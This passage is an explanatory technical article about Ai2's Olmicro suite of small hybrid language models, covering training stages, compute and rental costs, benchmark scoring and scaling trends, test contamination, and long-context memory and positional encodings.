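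Memorization is easier to study when models of different sizes are trained on the same text. If two Pythia models were trained on the same passages and only the larger one can reproduce a particular passage, the difference in size is the obvious explanation. Olmicro's pretraining covers about 7% of a six-trillion-token mix for the 275M model and about 85% for the 2.7B model, so the larger model may reproduce a passage that the smaller one can't because only the larger one was trained on it.

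Training every model on the same amount of text is less helpful for studying how ability grows with size. When training stopped, the large Pythia models still had a lot to gain from more text and the small ones had much less, so a curve through their scores understates what the extra size could have achieved. All the Olmicro models finish pretraining with the same ratio of text to model size, so their scores should follow a more regular trend, but that trend applies only when size and text increase together.

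Researchers can partly separate the two by comparing checkpoints from different model sizes after the same number of tokens. This holds the text constant only if all sizes read it in the same order, which they should first check in the training configuration.

PyTorchKR notes that Google and Meta made the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger "teacher" model. A difference between two such models may therefore reflect the teacher as well as their sizes.

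The fixed ratio of tokens to parameters applies only to pretraining. Every model then gets the same 100 billion tokens of mid-training, which is about 470 per parameter for the smallest model and 39 for the largest. If mid-training raises the small models' scores more, the reason may be that they saw more curated text for their size, 12 times as much for the smallest as for the largest, rather than that they learn better from it. The checkpoints from the end of pretraining therefore give a fairer comparison of the effect of size alone than the final models do.

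### Where the rule runs out

At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model with three billion non-embedding parameters needs six trillion tokens. Ai2's pretraining mix contained about that much text, so the technical report puts the recipe's limit near 3B. A 7B model would have needed 14 trillion tokens.

Ai2 could have trained larger models by repeating the text or lowering the ratio for them. Repeating everything two or three times might have worked reasonably well, but the largest models would then have been trained differently from the others. A researcher who found more memorisation in them could not have known whether size or repetition caused it.

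### The text in each stage

Ai2 very likely trained Olmicro on Dolma 3, the data collection it built for Olmo 3. The token counts match, at about six trillion for pretraining and 100 billion for each later stage. This doesn't prove that the data is the same, so the data files in the release are a better starting point for anyone who needs the exact contents. The description here comes from Ai2's technical report on Olmo 3.

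The pretraining mix consists largely of the usual sources for open models, with text from web crawls as a major part. Ai2 also converted a large collection of academic PDFs into plain text with its own software, olmOCR. After cleaning, it had a pool of nine trillion tokens. It took several steps to get from raw text to the final mix:

- Deduplication across the whole collection removed repeated copies of documents. Without this step, a page that appears on a thousand websites would have a thousand times the influence.
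- "Token-constrained mixing" set the proportions of the sources, taking into account how much text each one could supply.
- "Quality-aware upsampling" repeated the better documents, so that a good document could appear several times.

The last step matters to anyone studying memorisation because some repetition in the final mix is deliberate. They need to count how often a passage occurs in the training data, not just check whether it is there.

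For mid-training, Ai2 assembled a smaller mix, called Dolmino, to improve code, mathematics and question answering. It first tested individual sources in quick, inexpensive experiments, then combined the promising ones into full candidate mixes and trained on those. It judged each mix by how well the base model performed and how well that model responded to post-training.

Dolmino deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning. If Olmicro used it, the finished models were already trained on some material normally associated with post-training. A researcher testing whether reinforcement learning can produce step-by-step reasoning without such curated examples should therefore start from a pretraining checkpoint, though even that may have been trained on worked solutions from ordinary web pages.

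The PDFs were most useful in the third stage, because long documents are scarce on the web. Ai2's collection has 4.5 million documents of more than 32,000 tokens, totaling 380 billion tokens. They average about 84,000 tokens each, more than Olmicro can process at once.

The model still learns by predicting the next token in this stage, as xinli95's tutorial *OLMo 3 Long-Context Training* emphasises, and only the text changes. The mix, called Longmino, contains long documents, artificial tasks that require information from much earlier in the text, and shorter texts from mid-training. The shorter texts should help the model keep its existing skills. Olmo 3 7B trained on 50 billion tokens in this stage, while Olmo 3 32B and even Olmicro 275M trained on 100 billion.

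### Three separate runs

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each training step. A high rate makes for fast progress, but each batch is only a small sample of the text, so part of every correction is random. A single parameter $w$ whose best value is 0 is enough to show the consequence. Let each step be

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(w + \xi)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\xi$ is an independent random error with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The parameter soon gets close to 0 but never settles there. The variance of its position levels off at $\eta\sigma^2/(2-\eta)$, which is about $0.053\,\sigma^2$ for a learning rate of 0.1 and $0.005\,\sigma^2$ for a rate of 0.01. Lowering the rate late in training removes most of this jitter, and a model's loss often drops noticeably as a result.

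Ai2 lowered Olmicro's learning rate to zero in each of the three stages, according to PyTorchKR. Each later stage loaded only the weights from the previous one and started with a new optimizer. By contrast, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in one continuous run and carried the optimizer's running averages from each stage to the next.

Olmicro's mid-training always begins with an empty optimizer, so researchers can start it from any pretraining checkpoint in the same way that Ai2 started it from the last one. If mid-training instead continued the pretraining run, researchers starting from an earlier checkpoint would also have to decide how to handle the optimizer's averages and the learning rate, since both would differ from those in the original run.

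Training in separate stages may have produced slightly worse final models than a continuous run on the same text. When the learning rate goes back up at the start of a stage, some of the jitter returns, and the new optimizer takes a while to build up its averages. For a research suite, this seems an acceptable drawback.

The falling learning rate also complicates comparisons between checkpoints. If a skill improves suddenly near the end of pretraining, the model may have learned something new, or the lower rate may have revealed what it had already learned. Comparing Olmicro 2.7B after 423 billion tokens with the 275M model at the end of its pretraining holds the amount of text constant, but the larger model is still in the middle of its run and has not yet trained at a rate near zero. It would probably score higher after a short run that lowered the rate.

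### How far apart the checkpoints are

Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, except during long-context extension of the four models smaller than 2.7B, when it saved one every 5,000 steps.

Training steps are a poor unit for comparing models because the number of tokens per step depends on the batch size. The names of Ai2's older checkpoints include both the step and the token count. In *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, Ai2's collection of extra checkpoints for that model, step 10,000 corresponds to 21 billion tokens, or 2.1 million tokens per step. Pythia's batches were about the same size.

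Olmicro's batch sizes should be in its training configuration, but the published totals already give a good idea of the average. The five pretraining runs add up to 10,257 billion tokens and the mid-training runs to 500 billion. Long-context extension adds 100 billion for the 2.7B model, plus 400 billion for the others, which count as only 80 billion because their checkpoints are five times as far apart. Dividing by the number of checkpoints gives

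$$\frac{10{,}257 + 500 + 100 + 80}{1{,}707} \approx 6.4 \text{ billion tokens per 1,000 steps}$$

The average batch is therefore about 6.4 million tokens, three times as large as Pythia's. Batch sizes for individual models may differ considerably from this average, since developers often use larger batches for larger models. At the average spacing between checkpoints, the 275M model would have 66 pretraining checkpoints and the 2.7B model would have 791. If the small models used smaller batches, these counts would be closer together.

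Tokens are the more practical unit for studies across model families. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines the order in which models, including Pythia, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, acquire skills. It samples about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens. That limit would cover all of pretraining for Olmicro 275M and 450M, but only the first fifth for the 2.7B model. Within Olmicro, matching checkpoints by tokens per parameter can also be useful, because it compares the models at the same fraction of their pretraining.

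Researchers who want more closely spaced checkpoints from early training could rerun the start of training, as Ai2 did for OLMo 2 1B. Ai2 started from the original step-0 model and warned that the results could differ slightly because large training runs are not exactly repeatable. By the cost estimates below, the first 1,000 steps of the 275M model would take about 15 minutes on a server with eight B300 chips at Olmicro's average batch size.

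### Working out the cost

Each parameter generally takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its predictions. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The estimates of Merrill and colleagues are consistent with this rule. For Qwen 3 8B, with 36 trillion tokens, they give $1.73 \times 10^{24}$ operations, exactly what the formula predicts. For Olmicro 2.7B, it gives

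$$6 \times (2.54 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.27 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8.0 \times 10^{22}$$

This is less than a third of the computation for Olmo Hybrid and about a twentieth of that for Qwen 3 8B.

Each model is pretrained on $2{,}000\,N$ tokens, so pretraining takes about $12{,}000\,N^2$ operations. Doubling the size quadruples the computation, and each Olmicro model takes roughly three to four times as much as the next smaller one.

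A B300 chip can perform about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time moving data and waiting for each other. At the 50% utilization assumed in the technical report, a server (or node) with eight chips performs $9 \times 10^{15}$ useful operations per second and needs 8.9 million seconds, or 103 days, to train the 2.7B model. Sixteen nodes would take 6.4 days, which agrees with Ai2's "about a week".

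The table repeats this calculation for the other models. The node-days are the technical report's estimates, as given by PyTorchKR. The rental costs assume that an H100, an older Nvidia chip, rents for $2 per hour, as Ai2 did in its December 2025 report on Olmo 3. An H100 has a peak speed of about $0.99 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, and the calculation again assumes 50% utilization.

| Model | Operations, all stages | Days on one B300 node | Rent, all stages | Mid-training alone, on one B300 node | Rent, mid-training alone |
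|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | $7.9 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.0 | $900 | 4 hours | $140 |
| 450M | $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.8 | $2,400 | 7 hours | $250 |
| 810M | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 8.8 | $7,800 | 13 hours | $480 |
| 1.4B | $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 28 | $24,000 | 24 hours | $870 |
| 2.7B | $8.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 103 | $90,000 | 47 hours | $1,700 |

Training the whole suite once would take about 144 node-days and cost roughly $125,000. The 2.7B model accounts for more than 70% of that. B300 chips cost more per hour than H100s but do about 2.3 times as much work in that time, so the total would be the same if B300s rented for around $4.55 per hour.

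The main uncertainty is whether 50% utilization is realistic. Amirkhanyan and colleagues reached up to 57.4% when they repeated Olmo 3 7B's training on Google's chips. Ai2's utilization was lower when it trained the 32B model. The first 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes, which works out to about 30% of the chips' peak speed. At that rate, Olmicro 2.7B would cost $150,000 to train instead of $90,000.

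Ai2's round figures for Olmicro fall between these two cases. A week on 16 nodes implies about 46% for the 2.7B model. The announcement gives about a day for pretraining alone for the 275M model, which implies about 35%. Small models often use chips less efficiently because each step has less work to spread across them.

The formula also leaves out some computation, including the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. These comparisons take the most computation during long-context extension, so that stage will need somewhat more than mid-training, even though both use the same number of tokens. The table covers one successful run per model and excludes failed attempts, testing and the experiments that led to the recipe.

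For many studies, the cost of a single stage matters more than the total. Repeating mid-training ten times on the 275M model, each time with a different mix of text, would cost about $1,400 at 50% utilization. Ai2 also published smaller samples of the Olmo 3 data, with 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training. Training the 275M model on the larger sample once would take about six hours on a B300 node, so even some pretraining experiments fit within an ordinary academic budget.

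## Measuring the base models: test scores and the effect of size

A base model only continues text, so testers have to write each question as text whose natural continuation is the answer. They usually put a few solved questions from the same test before the real one. After five passages of the form "Question: … Answer: …", it is fairly clear what should follow a sixth that stops at "Answer:". The examples mainly show the format and don't change the model's parameters.

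### Scoring by likelihood and by generation

For a multiple-choice question, the model doesn't have to write anything. The software appends each possible answer to the prompt and works out how probable the model finds it. If an answer consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, its log-probability is

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The answer with the highest total probability counts as the model's choice. This favours short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4, and another has four tokens with probability 0.5 each. The totals are 0.12 and 0.0625, so the short answer is the model's choice. But the average probability per token (the geometric mean) is about 0.35 for the short answer and 0.5 for the long one, so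 dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens reverses the result. Both rules are reasonable, and the same model can get a question right under one and wrong under the other.

Another option is to list the answers in the prompt as A, B, C and D and compare only the probabilities of the four letters. This solves the length problem, but the model also has to connect the right answer with its letter. Weak models often can't do this and score around 25%, even when they assign a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the others. Pythia's chance-level score on MMLU may partly reflect this.

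Other tests do require the model to write. The software cuts off the output where the model starts a new question of its own, then grades what is left. For a math problem it extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. For a programming task it runs the code on a set of test cases. Reading-comprehension tests often give partial credit for overlapping words. If the expected answer is "Battle of Hastings" and the model writes "Battle of Hastings in 1066", three of its five words are correct (a precision of 0.6) and it has all three expected words (a recall of 1). The usual score, F1, combines the two:

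$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 1}{0.6 + 1} = 0.75$$

### The five groups in OlmoBaseEval

OlmoBaseEval is the collection of tests for base models that Ai2 introduced with Olmo 3. The tests fall into five groups, and a model's overall score is the plain average of its group scores.

| Group | What it tests | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and technology | School science, medicine, the science subjects of MMLU | Likelihood |
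| Multiple choice, other subjects | Humanities, social science, common sense, reading | Likelihood |
| Generative question answering | Short written answers, many of them about a given passage | Mostly word overlap or exact match |
| Mathematics | Word problems and competition problems | Final answer |
| Code | Short programs | Test cases |

Each of the three mathematics tests counts for a fifteenth of the overall score, however many questions it has, so an overall score of 50 doesn't mean that a model answered half the questions correctly. The score a model can get by guessing also differs between groups. It is about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options and practically zero in mathematics or code. A model that only guessed would probably average between 10 and 15 overall.

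Merrill and colleagues break the mathematics group into separate tests for larger models. GSM8K is the set of school word problems on which Pythia scored below 5%. GSM Symbolic changes the names and numbers in similar problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model | Training computation ($10^{23}$ operations) | GSM8K | GSM Symbolic | MATH | Mathematics average | Code average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
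| Olmo 3 7B | 2.6 | 75.2 | 48.4 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 30.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 2.6 | 74.3 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 55.1 | 32.4 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 5.5 | 80.9 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 65.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 17.3 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 52.0 | 67.2 | 46.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 5.4 | 86.3 | 68.6 | 4.6 | 53.2 | 47.3 |

Nemotron 3 Nano's MATH score of 4.6 looks wrong. The model has the best GSM8K and GSM Symbolic scores in the table, so it is unlikely to fail nearly every competition problem. It more likely writes its answers in a form that the software can't read. If it had scored 50 on MATH, its mathematics average would have been 68.3, the highest in the table. Running every model on the same software removes many differences between published scores, such as the choice of worked examples, but it can still put a model with unusual output at a disadvantage.

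### Olmicro 2.7B against models of similar size

Ai2 ran 37 other open base models through the same tests. According to PyTorchKR, these models range from 135 million to seven billion parameters. Olmicro 2.7B averaged 56.5, practically the same as Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, which averaged 56.7. Ai2 emphasises that Olmicro was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, compared with 11.2 trillion for SmolLM3. By the $6ND$ rule, SmolLM3 took about 2.5 times as much computation to train.

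Ai2's technical report puts the two averages at 56.6 and 56.9 instead. The discrepancy doesn't matter much, but it is as large as the gap between the models, which is a good reason to call the result a tie. The limited number of questions also adds some noise. The standard error of a score $p$ on a test with $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is 2.2 points on a test with 500 questions and 0.5 points on one with 10,000. An average over many tests is steadier than the score on any one of them, but a difference of 0.2 points is still too small to be a good reason for choosing one of these models over another.

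The models differ more within the groups. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026), a Japanese summary of the announcement, gives generative question answering scores of 68.6 for Olmicro 2.7B, 67.8 for SmolLM3 and 64.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B. The group includes SQuAD and CoQA, which ask about a given text, and DROP, which requires finding numbers in a passage and comparing them or calculating with them. Olmicro is well ahead of Qwen2.5 but only slightly ahead of SmolLM3. Taking question answering out of the overall averages leaves about 53.5 for Olmicro and 53.9 for SmolLM3 on the other four groups.

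In mathematics and code, Olmicro 2.7B scores lower than both Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B, a hybrid from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Local Model Watch attributes this to the rivals' training, which concentrated on these subjects. Among the larger models in the table above, Falcon-H1 7B also leads Olmo Hybrid by more than ten points in both subjects, although it took about twice as much computation to train. Olmicro probably uses the same data collection as the larger Olmo models, so the shortfall at both sizes suggests that Ai2's choice of training text is at least part of the reason.

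Olmicro scores well in question answering, so it is as good a subject as any model of its size for studying how models use information in a passage. Its mathematics score is weaker. Researchers studying arithmetic can choose stronger small models, but these usually come without their checkpoints and training data.

### Comparing models by training computation

Ai2 also estimated the training computation of the models whose developers had published token counts. Among those that used about as much computation as Olmicro 2.7B, only Falcon-H1 scored higher.

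This comparison leaves out distilled models, which learn to match the predictions of a larger teacher. The $6ND$ rule doesn't work for them because it counts only the student's training. For example, training a student with one billion parameters takes about six billion operations per token. If its teacher has 27 billion parameters, the teacher's prediction for the same token takes 54 billion operations, at two per parameter, which is nine times as much. Training the teacher took far more compute still. Some of that compute could be assigned to the teacher's other uses, but there is no obviously correct way to divide it, and how efficient the student looks would depend on the method chosen.

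A distilled model also gets more information from each token. Ordinary training shows a model only which word came next, while a teacher gives it a probability for every word that could have come next. The student can then learn, for example, that two continuations were almost equally good. Comparing models by the number of tokens they were trained on would therefore be unfair even if the teacher had required no compute.

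Leaving out distilled models makes the comparison cleaner but doesn't remove every contribution from larger models. Developers now often train on text generated by larger models, including worked solutions to math problems, and Ai2's mid-training mix for Olmo 3 contains such text. $6ND$ doesn't include the larger models' computation for this text either.

Falcon-H1 is the only family that beats Olmicro at a similar budget. It combines attention with Mamba2, the recurrent design that did worse than a plain transformer in Ai2's controlled experiments. Better data or a better training recipe can evidently outweigh the choice of recurrent layer, so the ranking of finished models is weak evidence of which layer is best.

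### How scores rise with size

The average score rises from 27.4 for Olmicro 275M to 56.5 for Olmicro 2.7B. Ai2 fitted a line to the four smaller models' scores against the logarithm of model size. Extended to 2.7 billion parameters, the line came within 0.3 points of the largest model's actual score.

The two end points are enough to estimate the slope. If the score is $s = a + b\log_{10} N$, then

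$$b \approx \frac{56.5 - 27.4}{\log_{10}(2.7 / 0.275)} = \frac{29.1}{0.992} \approx 29.3$$

A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 29 points higher, and one with twice as many about 8.8 points higher. Ai2's fitted line must have nearly the same slope, since it passes so close to the largest model's score. A straight line between the end points gives scores of about 34 at 450M, 41 at 810M and 48 at 1.4B, though the models' measured scores may be somewhat higher or lower.

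This slope also includes the effect of the larger models' extra training text. Suppose the score depends on both parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$s = c + p\log_{10} N + q\log_{10} D$$

From the smallest model to the largest, $N$ grows by a factor of 9.8 and $D$ by a factor of 8.5. On a logarithmic scale, $D$ therefore grows about 0.93 times as much as $N$, and the measured slope is

$$b \approx p + 0.93\,q \approx 29.3$$

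Any combination of $p$ and $q$ that satisfies this equation fits the end points equally well, so the slope could come mostly from size or mostly from text. Training computation grows by a factor of about 100 over the suite, so the 29.1 points amount to about 14.5 points for every tenfold increase.

Ai2's larger models offer a rough check on which description travels better. At seven billion parameters, the line based on size predicts a score of 68.6. Olmo Hybrid averaged 64.0 over the five groups after mid-training. That shortfall is no surprise, because Olmo Hybrid trained on less than half the text that Olmicro's recipe would require at that size. The line based on computation does much better:

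$$56.5 + 14.5 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{2.6 \times 10^{23}}{8.0 \times 10^{22}}\right) \approx 63.9$$

Such a close match must be partly luck. Olmo Hybrid has a different ratio of layers, and its score comes from before long-context extension, while Olmicro's comes from after it. The transformer Olmo 3 7B, with the same computation, averaged 61.7 at the same stage. Still, anyone using the Olmicro trend to plan a larger model should include the amount of training text in the calculation.

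#### How much the prediction proves

Fitting a line to four models and predicting the fifth is a better test than fitting a line to all five. But a line has two adjustable numbers, so four points leave only two more to reveal a poor fit. The fifth model adds one test, and a good prediction there could also be partly luck.

It is possible to estimate how much. Suppose the true trend is a straight line, but each model's score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, because of differences between training runs and the limited number of test questions. For these five sizes, the standard formula for extending a fitted line gives a typical prediction error of

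$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{(x_5 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{4}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}} \approx 1.65\,\sigma$$

where $x_i$ is the logarithm of the $i$th model's size and $\bar{x}$ is the average for the four smaller models. If individual scores were off by about one point, the typical error would be 1.65 points, and the prediction would still land within 0.3 points about one time in seven. The result is therefore good evidence that the trend isn't badly bent between 275M and 2.7B, but much weaker evidence that researchers can expect 0.3-point accuracy in general. They could get a better idea by training several copies of a small model with different random starting points and seeing how far their scores spread.

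The line can't continue forever in either direction. It would reach 100 at around 80 billion parameters and 0 at around 32 million, but even a model that guesses scores above 0.

The choice of tests also helps make the trend smooth. When Ai2 developed OlmoBaseEval, it studied how scores on different tests change with scale and how much of the variation is noise. This is sensible, because a test whose scores vary at random is useless for comparing training recipes. But it means that a smooth trend on OlmoBaseEval doesn't show that abilities in general develop smoothly.

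An average can also hide large jumps. If a model's score on one of the three mathematics tests rose by 30 points, the mathematics group would rise by 10 and the overall average by only 2. An increase of 2 points is easy to miss when the average rises by more than eight points between the 1.4B and 2.7B models. Researchers who want to predict a particular ability should fit a separate trend to it, and shouldn't expect the prediction to be as good.

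### Which abilities appear at which size

Ai2 reports that the 275M model already has many of the abilities it measured. The model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance and solves some mathematics and coding problems. Its overall score, an average of 27.4 over five groups of tests, is consistent with this. To reach the same total of 137 points on multiple choice alone, the model would have to average 68.5 across the two multiple-choice groups, about as well as Olmo 3 7B after pretraining. A good part of its score must therefore come from questions that require it to write an answer.

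Other abilities are barely present even in the largest model. Before any further training, Olmicro 2.7B solves 37.4% of MATH-500 but succeeds in only 1.5% of attempts at AIME 2026, a set of problems from the qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. With so few successes, it will be difficult to use the base models to study how the ability to solve such problems first appears.

A model can score low on a test even when it has learned something relevant. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right, it solves the whole problem 2.8% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 10.7% of the time, and at 90%, 34.9% of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but scores on a test that checks only the final answer stay near zero at first and then rise steeply. A researcher looking for when an ability appears should therefore also measure the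 probability the model assigns to the correct solution. Ai2 used a measure of this kind, bits per byte, in the small-scale architecture experiments for Olmo Hybrid.

Some abilities depend more on the stage of training than on size. The larger Olmo models give some indication of what to expect. Olmo 3 7B's mathematics score more than doubled during mid-training, while its score for written answers rose only slightly. A study that used only pretraining checkpoints would therefore miss much of the development of mathematical ability.

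Scores can also fall between mid-training and the finished model. Olmo 3 7B's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.6, and Olmo Hybrid's fell from 61.2 to 55.1. The likely cause is long-context extension, the stage in between. Olmicro went through the same kind of stage, so its final models may be worse at mathematics than earlier checkpoints from the same runs. Testing the last mid-training checkpoint of each size would take an afternoon and show whether they are.

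The drop may also depend on size, which would be worth checking. The small models got more long-context training relative to their size, so if that stage reduces mathematical ability, they could have lost more of it. That would make the slope of 29 points slightly too steep.

### Test questions in the training data

All these scores are reliable only if the models had not seen the answers in advance. Most tests are public, and copies of their questions turn up on websites, in code repositories and in collections of exercises. If a copy gets into the training text, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out.

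Even a little contamination can affect a close comparison. Suppose a model would normally answer 40% of a test correctly, but gets 90% right on questions it has seen. If 5% of the questions were in its training data, its score would rise by $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$ points. If 0.4% of them were, it would rise by 0.2 points, as much as the gap between Olmicro 2.7B and SmolLM3.

Because the training data is available, anyone can search it for these copies. A common method is to break each test question into overlapping runs of words, search the training text for the same runs, and flag the questions with many matches. Ai2's Olmo 3 release includes a program for this, called decon. A much higher score on the flagged questions than on the unflagged ones suggests memorisation, although the flagged questions might also be easier, since well-known questions are often about well-known facts.

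SQuAD and DROP use passages from Wikipedia, so a model trained on web text has very probably seen many of them. That is much less serious than seeing the questions with their answers, but it could help a little, and these tests are in the group where Olmicro does best. Searching for matching words misses translations, paraphrases, and new problems written to imitate a test. Whether such imitations count as contamination or legitimate practice is partly a matter of opinion.

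Checkpoints allow a stronger test. If a flagged question appears at a known point in training, a researcher can measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer just before and after that point. A sudden increase for that question, with no change for similar ones, would be hard to explain without memorisation. Researchers can also remove the matching documents and repeat mid-training, which takes little compute for the 275M model. Ai2 notes that outside researchers have already used its earlier open releases to trace the reuse of human-written text.

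Outsiders can check only indirectly whether a model with private training data, such as Qwen2.5 3B, has memorized test questions. They can give it the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word, or they can change the question and see whether its score drops. GSM Symbolic uses the second method, and every model in the mathematics table scores 16 to 27 points lower on it than on GSM8K. Some of the drop is not due to memorization, because GSM Symbolic includes longer versions of the problems with extra conditions.

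Olmo 3 has the largest drop in the table, at 26.8 points, and Olmo Hybrid drops by 25.1. Nemotron-H 8B, which Merrill and colleagues also tested, scores about as well as they do on GSM8K (76.8) but loses only 21.4 points. The two Olmo models may have been trained on more problems that closely resemble GSM8K, or they may just be worse at longer calculations. Ai2 has published the training data, so researchers can check the first explanation by searching for such problems. If Olmicro's mathematics scores show the same drop, they can also test that explanation on a model small enough to retrain.

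## Running the models on long inputs

All five Olmicro models accept up to 65,536 tokens, or roughly a hundred pages of English. To continue a text that long, a model needs memory for its weights, for the keys and values of every earlier token in each attention layer (the KV cache), and for the state of each Gated DeltaNet layer.

### The memory calculation

The size of the KV cache depends on how many sets of keys and values an attention layer stores per token. Several query heads can share one set, so this number is often smaller than the number of heads. With eight sets, 128 entries in each key and each value, and two bytes per entry, one layer stores

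$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes per token}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. For 65,536 tokens that makes 268,435,456 bytes, or exactly 256 MiB. (A MiB is 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is 1,024 MiB.) Merrill and colleagues give 128 MiB for a layer of the same shape at half the length.

Olmicro 2.7B has six attention layers, so its KV cache takes 1,536 MiB. PyTorchKR gives the technical report's total as 1.55 GiB, which leaves about 48 MiB for the 24 recurrent layers, or 2 MiB each. The 275M model has two attention layers and eight recurrent ones. Its KV cache takes 512 MiB, and the published total is 520 MiB, which leaves 1 MiB per recurrent layer.

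| Model | KV cache | Recurrent states | Total | Total if every layer used attention | Weights at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275M | 512 MiB | 8 MiB | 520 MiB | 2.50 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| 450M | 768 MiB | 12 MiB | 780 MiB | 3.75 GiB | 0.8 GiB |
| 810M | 768 MiB | 24 MiB | 792 MiB | 3.75 GiB | 1.5 GiB |
| 1.4B | 1,024 MiB | 32 MiB | 1.03 GiB | 5.00 GiB | 2.6 GiB |
| 2.7B | 1,536 MiB | 48 MiB | 1.55 GiB | 7.50 GiB | 5.0 GiB |

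The technical report's totals are calculated from the models' settings, not measured. The figure of eight sets of keys and values is inferred from those totals, but the inference is fairly safe because eight reproduces all five. It also gives the 7.50 GiB that oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary, quotes from Ai2 for an all-attention model of the largest size. The number can be checked in the released configuration files, where Hugging Face models normally list it as `num_key_value_heads`.

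Short texts benefit much less. A recurrent state of 2 MiB takes as much memory as the keys and values of 512 tokens, so for shorter texts a recurrent layer in the three larger models needs more memory than an attention layer would.

### What the saving is worth

On a laptop or a consumer graphics card, the 2.7B model and a full-length text need about 6.6 GiB of memory. With attention in every layer, they would need 12.5 GiB, too much for an 8 GiB card. Even 6.6 GiB is a tight fit on that card because the software also needs working memory.

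The smaller cache also speeds up generating text. To produce each new token, the chip has to read all the weights and the whole cache from memory, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second could produce at most about 14 tokens per second at the end of a 65,536-token text, compared with about seven for the all-attention version. Processing the prompt is still slow because the work of the six attention layers grows with the square of the text's length, although it is only a fifth of what thirty such layers would do.

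A server gains more, because all requests share one copy of the weights but each needs its own cache. A 24 GiB card with 2 GiB set aside for working memory has about 17 GiB left after loading the 2.7B model, enough for ten full-length requests at once. The same card would have room for two with the all-attention version.

Reinforcement learning is similar. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the training software rewards the good ones, so much of the computing time goes into generating text. An attempt of 8,192 tokens takes 240 MiB of memory in Olmicro 2.7B and would take 960 MiB if every layer used attention. With 16 GiB available, 68 attempts could run in parallel instead of 17. Local Model Watch also lists parallel requests, reinforcement learning and long inputs on laptops as the main uses of the memory saving.

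Recurrent layers make it harder to reuse computation when many requests begin with the same text. For attention layers, software can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them up to any token. A recurrent state can't be cut back to an earlier point, so the software has to save a copy of it exactly where the shared text ends. The copy is small, but serving programs written for transformers don't necessarily save one.

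### How attention layers usually keep track of order

Long inputs are difficult because of position as well as memory. An attention layer's comparison of queries and keys does not depend on where a token stands in the text. Shuffling the vectors of the earlier tokens before they enter the layer would not change its output for the last token, which would still be the same average of the same values.

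Transformers therefore usually add a positional encoding. The most common one, rotary position embedding (RoPE), splits every query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair from a query at position $m$ and one from a key at position $n$, the contribution to the score is

$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)^\top (R_{n\theta}\,k) = q^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

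where $R_\phi$ is a rotation by the angle $\phi$ and $\theta$ is the angle per token. Only the difference $n-m$ remains on the right. The score therefore depends on how far apart the two tokens are, which is usually what matters in language.

Each pair turns at a different speed. In the original version, a head with 128 entries has 64 pairs, and pair $i$ (counting from 0) turns by $10{,}000^{-i/64}$ radians per token. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, so its angle can distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens, so its angle can separate nearby tokens from distant ones.

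### Why stretching RoPE causes trouble

If a model trains on texts of at most 8,192 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only 54 degrees over that distance, and 14 of the 64 pairs never complete a full turn. The layer learns to use these pairs within the range of angles that occur in training.

If a query and a key point in the same direction before rotation, the slowest pair contributes the cosine of the angle between them after rotation, which falls from 1 to about 0.59 over the first 8,192 tokens of distance. In a 65,536-token input, the distance can be much larger. The cosine reaches −1 at 27,000 tokens and returns to 1 at 54,000, so this pair gives a token that far away the same score as an adjacent one, which training did not prepare the layer to handle.

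The simplest remedy is to divide all positions by eight, which brings every angle back into the range seen in training. But the fastest pair then turns by only an eighth of a radian between neighbours instead of a full radian, and the model loses much of its ability to tell adjacent tokens apart. YaRN, the method Ai2 used for Olmo 3, slows down the slow pairs and leaves the fast ones alone, with a gradual transition between them. It works much better, but the layer still has to adjust because some angles now correspond to different distances.

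### Doing without positional encodings

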